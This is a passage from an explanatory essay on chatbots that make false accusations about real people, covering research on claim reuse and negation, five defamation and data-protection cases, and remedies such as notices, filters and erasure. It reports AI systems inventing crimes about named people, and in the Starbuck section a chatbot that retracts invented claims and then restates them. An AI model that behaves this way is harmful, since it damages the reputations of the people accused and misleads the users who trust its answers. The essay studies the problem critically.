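Reuse made the false claim 7.29 percentage points more common but reduced endorsement by 8.33 points. The models' wording became more cautious, often presenting the claim as something other people believed. But in Baum and colleagues' experiments, such wording did almost nothing to protect the person accused. Changing an article from "Reed is a thief" to "some accounts describe Reed as a thief" would reduce endorsement on Liu's measure but might harm Reed just as much.

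The average rise in false claims came mostly from one model, Kimi, which accounted for six of the seven extra articles. Two of the other three models showed no change. The false claim was also very common without any reuse, because the outside material kept repeating it and contained three false accounts for every correct one. But if the company stops its chatbot from accusing Reed, new false accounts should mostly stop appearing. Unlike the claim about Reed, Liu's facts were not accusations, and no people read the articles.

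In a second experiment, Liu removed the specific false detail from some of the earlier articles before the models reused them, but this barely affected what they wrote next. Across the twelve facts, the false claim appeared without a rejection in 35 of 48 articles when the detail was left in and 36 of 48 when it was removed. One false claim moved a NASA briefing from Washington to Houston. After Liu had edited out the city, a model still wrote, "Most community posts place the event in Houston", because it had other sources. Similarly, if the company removed the word "theft" from its notice, chatbots could still get it from the newspaper.

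### Do models lose the "not"?

People sometimes forget the "not" in a denial, and a model that reads "Dana Reed does not have a conviction" might also miss it. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would be a correct answer to the second question. But when a model answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

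The models were more likely to repeat an answer they were confident in, even though knowing the capital of Spain should make it easier to avoid naming it. The researchers examined the inner workings of several open models and found that a "not" weakened the original answer and strengthened an alternative the model favoured, such as Paris. If the original answer was strong enough, the model still gave it.

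These rates don't mean that a chatbot would misread half of all denials, because naming something that is not the capital of Spain is an unusual request, and a model with the notice in front of it only has to report what the notice contains. The result is more worrying for a model that was trained on the notice and has to answer without it. If that model strongly associates Reed with theft, a weak "not" might not be enough to cancel the association. This is my extrapolation, since the study didn't test denials in training data.

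Varshney, Raj and colleagues (2025) reported in *Investigating and Addressing Hallucinations of LLMs in Tasks Involving Negation* that older open models such as LLaMA-2-chat made up a good deal of false information in tasks involving negation. A model that checks other models' answers may also have difficulty with negation, since Seo, Moon and Lim found in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* that models struggled to detect invented claims in negated text.

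*Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found that larger models handled negation worse than smaller ones. It suggests that models see too few negations because people mostly write about what is true. This may have changed. In the 2026 tests, the largest of three Gemma models repeated its original answer 37% of the time, compared with 61% for the smallest. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is rough.

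This is another reason for the notice to use the clean-record wording.

### What each remedy shows, and to whom

| Remedy | What it reveals | Who can find out | What would make it less conspicuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction in the conversation | The accusation | The user who has already seen it | Leaving it out of other users' conversations |
| Standing notice | The accusation and the denial | Everyone who asks about Reed, and other chatbots if the notice is on the web | Sending it only to accounts that received the false answer |
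| Name filter | That the company treats the name specially | Anyone who types the name, including people who share it | A short, ordinary answer in place of an error message |
| Training the model to refuse one topic | The name and the subject of the accusation | Anyone who compares its answers about different people | The same answer for every private individual |
| Exact unlearning | Perhaps a gap where people expect information | People who know what the model ought to know | Little more is possible, and the model may still invent the claim |
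| News report about the error | The accusation, the denial and often the remedy | The public, and later models | Avoiding remedies that are strange enough to be news |

The remedies also affect one another. A filter that looks like a malfunction attracts reporters, their articles repeat the accusation, and chatbots that search the web can then retrieve those articles. At least the first two steps happened with OpenAI's filter.

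A general rule against discussing private individuals' criminal records looks like the best choice for Reed. It would also protect people who don't yet know that the chatbot has accused them. Users with a legitimate reason to ask would have to consult official records, but they should do that anyway rather than rely on a model's guess.

The same rule wouldn't work for Hood or Turley, because users expect a chatbot to know about public figures. For them, the company could have the chatbot check reliable sources before making any claim of wrongdoing, and leave the claim out if none support it. But reliable sources about Hood and Turley now include many articles about ChatGPT's false claims.

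## Complaints and lawsuits over false AI claims about people

Newspapers repeated ChatGPT's false claims about Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley because both men had complained in public. Other people have taken similar complaints to courts and regulators. Their cases show what they asked the companies to do, whether the accusation reappeared, and roughly who heard about it.

| Person | False claim | Latest stage of the dispute |
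|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, Australian mayor | He went to prison for bribery (ChatGPT) | OpenAI agreed to filter the claim in April 2023, and Hood never went to court |
| Mark Walters, American radio host | A lawsuit accused him of embezzlement (ChatGPT) | A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen, Norwegian private citizen | He murdered two of his sons (ChatGPT) | His complaint is pending with Ireland's data protection regulator |
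| Robby Starbuck, American activist | He committed sexual assault and other crimes (Google's chatbots) | A Delaware court refused to dismiss his suit in July 2026 |
| James Keene, American author | He is serving a life sentence for three murders (Google's search summaries) | A federal court let most of his suit proceed in September 2026, and he amended it in October |

No court has yet tested the evidence in the two cases against Google, so Starbuck's and Keene's claims about the company are still unproven.

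### Who had already seen the accusation

Prakash (2023), in *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery*, reported that Hood heard about the false claim from constituents. His lawyers say he had worked for the banknote company at the centre of the scandal and had in fact reported the bribes. In late March 2023 they gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the error or face a lawsuit, and within days the story was international news.

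Publicity suited Hood better than it would suit most people. Some of his voters had already seen the accusation, so a public denial could reach them. He could also explain why his name appeared alongside the word "bribery", which a denial alone would not have explained.

Mark Walters had far less to correct. In May 2023 his friend Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun-rights website, gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had just filed the suit against the attorney general of Washington State. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open the link. Riehl kept trying, and it eventually described a lawsuit accusing Walters of embezzling the foundation's money.

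OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes how Riehl checked ChatGPT's claim. He searched online and found nothing, the case number belonged to an unrelated case, and the head of the foundation told him the story was made up. He knew it was false within 90 minutes, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog.

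OpenAI's lawyers wanted to show that Riehl had never believed the claim, but a footnote in their brief mentions his testimony that at one point he suspected ChatGPT had found some other lawsuit against Walters, in files the public couldn't see. He had known Walters for more than a decade and had the real complaint in front of him, yet he still looked for a way the claim could be partly true. A parent who has never met Dana Reed, the school treasurer, would have much less to check a claim against.

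The next day Riehl and Walters entered the exact same prompts, and ChatGPT didn't repeat the accusation. Walters knew of no other time ChatGPT had made it. He sued a month later without asking for a retraction. At that point, Riehl was the only known reader of the accusation, and he no longer took it seriously.

Walters' lawsuit gave the false claim a much larger audience. He and the head of the foundation went on his radio show to say the claim was false, and the court put the show's audience at 1.2 million for each 15-minute segment. Walters told friends that he had made "global news". Two years later, Bar and Bench in India reported in *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* that ChatGPT had called him a plaintiff in the lawsuit it was summarizing, when it had called him the defendant.

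By the break-even ratio worked out earlier, a correction that reaches no believers has no benefit to offset any harm among newcomers. But it isn't clear that the newcomers thought worse of Walters. He testified that the ChatGPT answer had not harmed him and agreed that "all coverage is good coverage" for someone in his line of work. Listeners who already liked him may have sympathised. A school treasurer, with no radio show to promote, would probably gain less from the coverage.

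### A private man in the news

Of the five cases, Arve Hjalmar Holmen's is the most like Reed's. According to *Complaint* (2025), which the Austrian privacy group noyb filed on his behalf, he had never held public office or attracted public attention. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third, and received 21 years in prison. It got his home town and number of sons right, and the ages it invented for the two victims were about as far apart as those of his real children.

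Nobody besides Holmen is known to have seen ChatGPT's answer. The complaint describes a fear that it might leak into his community, and Euronews (2025) quoted Holmen explaining that fear: "Some think that 'there is no smoke without fire'." But noyb had to publish the story to make his case, and newspapers and broadcasters then repeated it. BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* quoted the passage about the two boys in the pond. Far more people have now read that passage than would have read it in a single chat, although nearly all of them learned at the same time that the story was false.

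By then ChatGPT had apparently stopped telling the false story. OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned an older version and that ChatGPT could now search the web. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* also found that the chatbot no longer repeated the story. A routine update had already ended the false answers, so the publicity can't have been the cause.

Holmen and noyb still had reasons to continue. OpenAI had answered his first complaint with only a template reply. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that they also worried the false information might remain inside the model. The model may never have stored that information, but it could still generate another false murder claim.

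Web search fixed the problem but may also have brought part of it back, because a chatbot that looks up Holmen's name today will find articles about the false murder story.

As of late November 2026, noyb listed the complaint as pending. The Norwegian regulator had passed it to Ireland's, and the last recorded update was from June 2025.

### Corrections that did not last

James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and later helped the FBI gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, in exchange for a pardon. His memoir became a television series. His case against Google began with searches for his net worth. He alleges that in May and June 2025, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it generates above search results, stated that he was serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women. The system may have confused him with Hall.

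According to the court's account, quoted in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), Keene complained three times in about a month, and Google allegedly apologised each time and blamed its AI. Unless Keene passed the apologies on, they did not reach the relatives, friends and acquaintances who had seen the first two summaries.

It also didn't stop the errors, if Keene is right. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) lists the new statements in the complaint he filed on October 14:

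| Date in 2026 | What the summary allegedly stated |
|---|---|
| June 15 | He was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina |
| July 8 | He was a "successful drug/gun dealer" |
| September 27 | He was a "former drug-dealing kingpin" |
| September 28 | He went to prison for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy |

The Butner claim had also appeared in 2025, according to the earlier complaint. The others are new, which makes them harder to prevent, since a filter for "life sentence" would miss "kingpin". These claims also contain some truth, because Keene received a ten-year sentence for a drug offence, though a court later expunged the conviction. If Google simply answered that he has a clean record, it would confuse people who have seen the series.

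Publicity is riskier while the false answers continue. People who read about Keene's lawsuit may search for his name, and some could get a new false accusation from Google with no correction. Google had not answered the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it.

Starbuck made his first request for a correction publicly. In December 2023 he tagged Google's chief executive in a post on X, saying the company's Bard chatbot had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. He posted again in February 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025. All 22 statements he is suing over came after those letters, between August 14 and October 17 that year.

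*Complaint* (Starbuck, 2025) also describes a correction that failed within a single conversation. On August 14, Google's Gemma chatbot reportedly admitted that it had invented accusations of sexual abuse against Starbuck. The same reply claimed that the women, who were also invented, had really accused him of mistreating them at work. Later that day, the chatbot repeated the claim that several women had accused him of assault. The experiments with chatbots ended with the correction, so they don't show what the chatbot would have generated next. A parent who gets an apology for the false claim about Reed might get a different false claim by asking one more question.

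According to PPC Land, Google responded that most of the issues concerned Bard and that it had dealt with them in 2023. That doesn't address the 2025 statements, which came from later products.

It is hard to tell how many people saw the false claims. Starbuck's figure of 2,843,917 users came from Google's AI, which he accuses of constantly making things up. Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, accepted the number for now, because a Delaware judge deciding whether to dismiss a case asks only whether an allegation could be true. Better evidence comes from two people who approached Starbuck in 2025. One asked him whether there were assault allegations, and the other seemed to believe that he had taken part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Their names aren't in the complaint, and his lawyer has acknowledged that he may later have to identify them.

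### What American and English law ask of a correction

A person who wants to sue often has a reason to ask for a retraction first. Walters couldn't recover punitive damages, which punish the defendant, partly because he had never asked OpenAI to retract the claim. A request also puts the company on notice. Public figures in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Adams notes that courts can infer malice from a refusal to retract. *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), written by two lawyers for Bloomberg Government, predicts that judges will treat a failure to act after notice as evidence of recklessness.

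A person can request a retraction in a private letter. It is less clear what correction the law expects for a chatbot's claim, because legislators wrote many retraction laws for newspapers. California's, for example, covers news publications and broadcasters and calls for a correction about as conspicuous as the original statement. That makes sense when the same subscribers read both. If a chatbot accused Reed in forty separate conversations, an equally conspicuous correction would be forty messages. A notice shown to everyone who looks Reed up would be more conspicuous than the original accusation.

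In English and American law, someone who repeats a libel can be as liable as the person who started it, and attributing the claim to ChatGPT is not generally a defence. But courts read a statement as a whole, so a notice that repeats an accusation and clearly calls it false is not normally treated as an accusation. English lawyers call the accusation the bane and the correction the antidote. A hedged notice, such as one stating that the claim "may be inaccurate", contains a weaker antidote and is legally riskier.

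Under the law, a reasonable reader takes in the accusation and the denial together. But real readers sometimes remember the accusation and forget the "not", so a notice that is legally safe for the company can still harm Reed.

Information that counters a false claim also has to be where people will see it. Google argued that users could easily have checked the summaries in Keene's case, because they linked to a Wikipedia page that didn't contain the false claims. The judge replied that many ordinary users would have no reason to look further. Google also relied on a general warning that its AI can make mistakes, but both American judges refused to consider such warnings before seeing evidence of what users were shown.

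Courts differ on whether the reader's belief matters. In Georgia, Walters lost partly because Riehl did not believe the claim. According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, his lawyers had argued that a user could reasonably take ChatGPT's answers as fact because OpenAI offered it as a research tool. Adams pointed out that the test in Delaware is only whether a reader would understand the statement as damaging. English law requires serious harm to reputation, and according to Inforrm, a claimant would struggle to show this if the only reader was a sceptic. None of these tests quite covers the parent who rejects the accusation against Reed but no longer wants Reed near the cash box.

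The repetition rule has an exception for lawsuits. Reporters can generally repeat an accusation if they give a fair and accurate account of court proceedings. A person who sues over a false claim therefore makes it legally safer for newspapers to print it.

### Rectification and erasure in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the EU and Norway, covers false AI claims about people under its rules on inaccurate data. Companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to rectification, and Article 17 a right to erasure in certain circumstances. Article 19 requires the company to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data about the correction or erasure, unless that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

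In his complaint, Holmen asks for most of this. He wants the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false output and adjust its model to produce accurate results about him. He also asks for a temporary limit on the use of his data, with notice to everyone who received the output. That last request is close to the targeted correction that would suit Reed.

It is unclear how fully a company can correct a model's false claims about a person. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb complained that ChatGPT gave people no way to correct false information about themselves. In an earlier dispute over a date of birth, OpenAI told noyb that it couldn't correct the data and could only block certain prompts. Blocking might satisfy a regulator but make the missing answers about a person conspicuous, as ChatGPT's name filter did.

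In Holmen's case, there may be no stored record of a murder to erase. An invented claim may not even count as personal data. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argues that this depends on whether the output appears fictional or factual. The story about Holmen surely appears factual, since it included his correct name, home town and number of children.

In 2026 the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google after its AI Overviews linked two publishing companies to scams and subscription traps. The system had apparently confused the publishers with other companies. The publishers had sent Google a formal demand to stop, but Google did not correct the information, according to ASIS International. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026) reports that the court considered an AI Overview to be Google's own content, not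 just a list of other people's pages. By October, *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) counted two German courts that had treated AI answers as the platform's own speech.

An injunction orders the company to stop making the claim or face a fine. The company doesn't have to tell anyone that the claim was made, so in theory an injunction draws less attention to the claim than any other court remedy.

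### Whether the person can choose silence

None of these rules requires someone in Reed's position to accept a public notice. Reed could privately ask the company to erase the claim and to contact only the accounts that received the false answer. In Europe, Reed could also complain to a regulator without telling the press. Under American law, Reed could choose whether to demand a retraction, though not demanding one might reduce the damages available later.

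Reed has less control over the choice once the company replies. A retraction law that rewards a company for publishing a correction doesn't usually require it to ask whether the person still wants one. The company may prefer a conspicuous notice because it looks responsible. Reed should therefore specify in the letter what the company should do and what it should not publish. A private settlement could make those terms binding.

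A lawsuit gives the person much less control over who sees the false claim. The complaint normally names the person and describes the accusation in detail, and anyone can read it. Starbuck's complaint lists many accusations, with dates, because he has to show exactly what Google's products generated. The legal press took much of its material on the other cases from similar filings.

### How much attention these disputes attract

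The case of Mario Costeja González is the best-known warning about trying to remove information through the courts. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed notices of a property auction connected with his social security debts. Years later, searches for his name still brought up the notices. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people could, in some circumstances, make a search engine remove such links from searches for their name. The newspaper could keep the notices online.

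Costeja González's legal victory made his old debts newsworthy again, and they became famous. In 2015 Spain's data protection authority refused to have Google remove links to commentary about the case, because by then it was a matter of public interest.

The notices about Costeja González were true, so his case, like Streisand's, is about attention and not false belief. It was also the first of its kind. Google has since received requests to remove millions of links, and almost nobody can name another person who made one. An estimate based on his case would therefore overstate the risk that a request draws attention.

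Quiet removals can still be detected. Xue, Magno and colleagues (2016), in *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media*, studied 283 British news pages that Google had delisted and identified 80 of the people who had requested the delistings. Someone can identify the requester by searching for each name in an article and seeing which search leaves the article out. A chatbot that answers questions about the caretaker but not about Reed has the same weakness. However, a person who can be identified this way attracts attention only if somebody cares enough to look.

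The disputes over AI have a similar bias. Suppose 1,000 people complain about false accusations, companies quietly fix 990 of them, and the other ten people sue and make the news. Newspaper readers would hear only about cases with wide publicity, though these make up 1% of the total. The real proportions are unknown, but the Bloomberg Government article notes that most American cases had ended in dismissal or a quiet settlement by December 2025. Starbuck also sued Meta over a chatbot's claim that he had joined the Capitol attack, but later dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

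The people who go public are also unusual. Hood was a politician, Walters had a radio show, Starbuck is an activist who campaigns online, and Keene's life was made into a television series. Holmen was a private citizen, but a campaigning organisation supported him. People used to publicity may mind it less, and journalists are more likely to cover them.

Most of the attention also had causes other than the corrections. Reporters covered Walters's lawsuit because it was an early test of whether a company can libel someone through a chatbot. They would probably have written about it even if OpenAI had issued a perfect correction, or none. Later lawsuits of this kind should attract less interest, unless the plaintiff is famous or the accusation is especially lurid. To isolate the effect of a correction, researchers would need to compare similar people who were falsely accused but received different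 remedies, and count searches for their names before and after.

### The case for going public anyway

Keeping a complaint private does little good if the request doesn't work. Holmen got a template reply. Keene got three apologies and Starbuck wrote twice to the legal department, but both say the accusations continued. By contrast, OpenAI agreed to filter the claims about Hood within weeks of his threat to sue. This doesn't prove that publicity made the difference, since the threat of a lawsuit could have been enough, but someone whose private requests had been ignored could reasonably try going public.

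The benefit of a lawsuit depends on how many people would otherwise get the accusation from the product. It was close to zero for Walters, because even deliberate attempts failed to reproduce the error, but it could be large for Keene. According to his complaint, tens of millions of users a day can access the summaries, though that is the audience for all of Google's summaries and few of those people search for Jimmy Keene. If a lawsuit did stop the false answers, everyone who looked him up later would benefit, including people who had never heard of the case.

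Some accusations also do too much damage to leave uncorrected. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over a summary stating that the state's attorney general had sued the company. According to Quinn Emanuel, customers cancelled contracts after the summary appeared. The company is seeking more than $100 million. That claim was about a business, but an individual could lose a job over a similar one. Other people would already believe the accusation, so the individual may need a correction that employers and customers can find on their own.

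A lawsuit can produce a public record that a claim is false even if the person loses. OpenAI defended itself against Walters by arguing that the embezzlement claim was so plainly wrong that no reasonable user would have believed it. OpenAI also said in its brief that no such allegations against him existed. Google hasn't claimed that the statements about Starbuck are true either. However, the July 2026 ruling did not decide whether they were false, because the judge had to assume at that stage that Starbuck's allegations were correct.

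If Holmen wins, others may benefit too, because companies may have to give everyone in Europe a workable way to correct false claims. His own name will still appear beside the false story of the murdered boys. He agreed to that exposure, and his case may spare others from having to accept it. A company that publishes a notice about someone who never asked for it exposes that person in the same way without their agreement.

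German courts partly avoid this problem because they usually publish their decisions with the parties' names removed. The summary of the Munich ruling that Moody quotes explains why Google lost while referring to the publishers only as two publishers in the city, but other news outlets printed their names.
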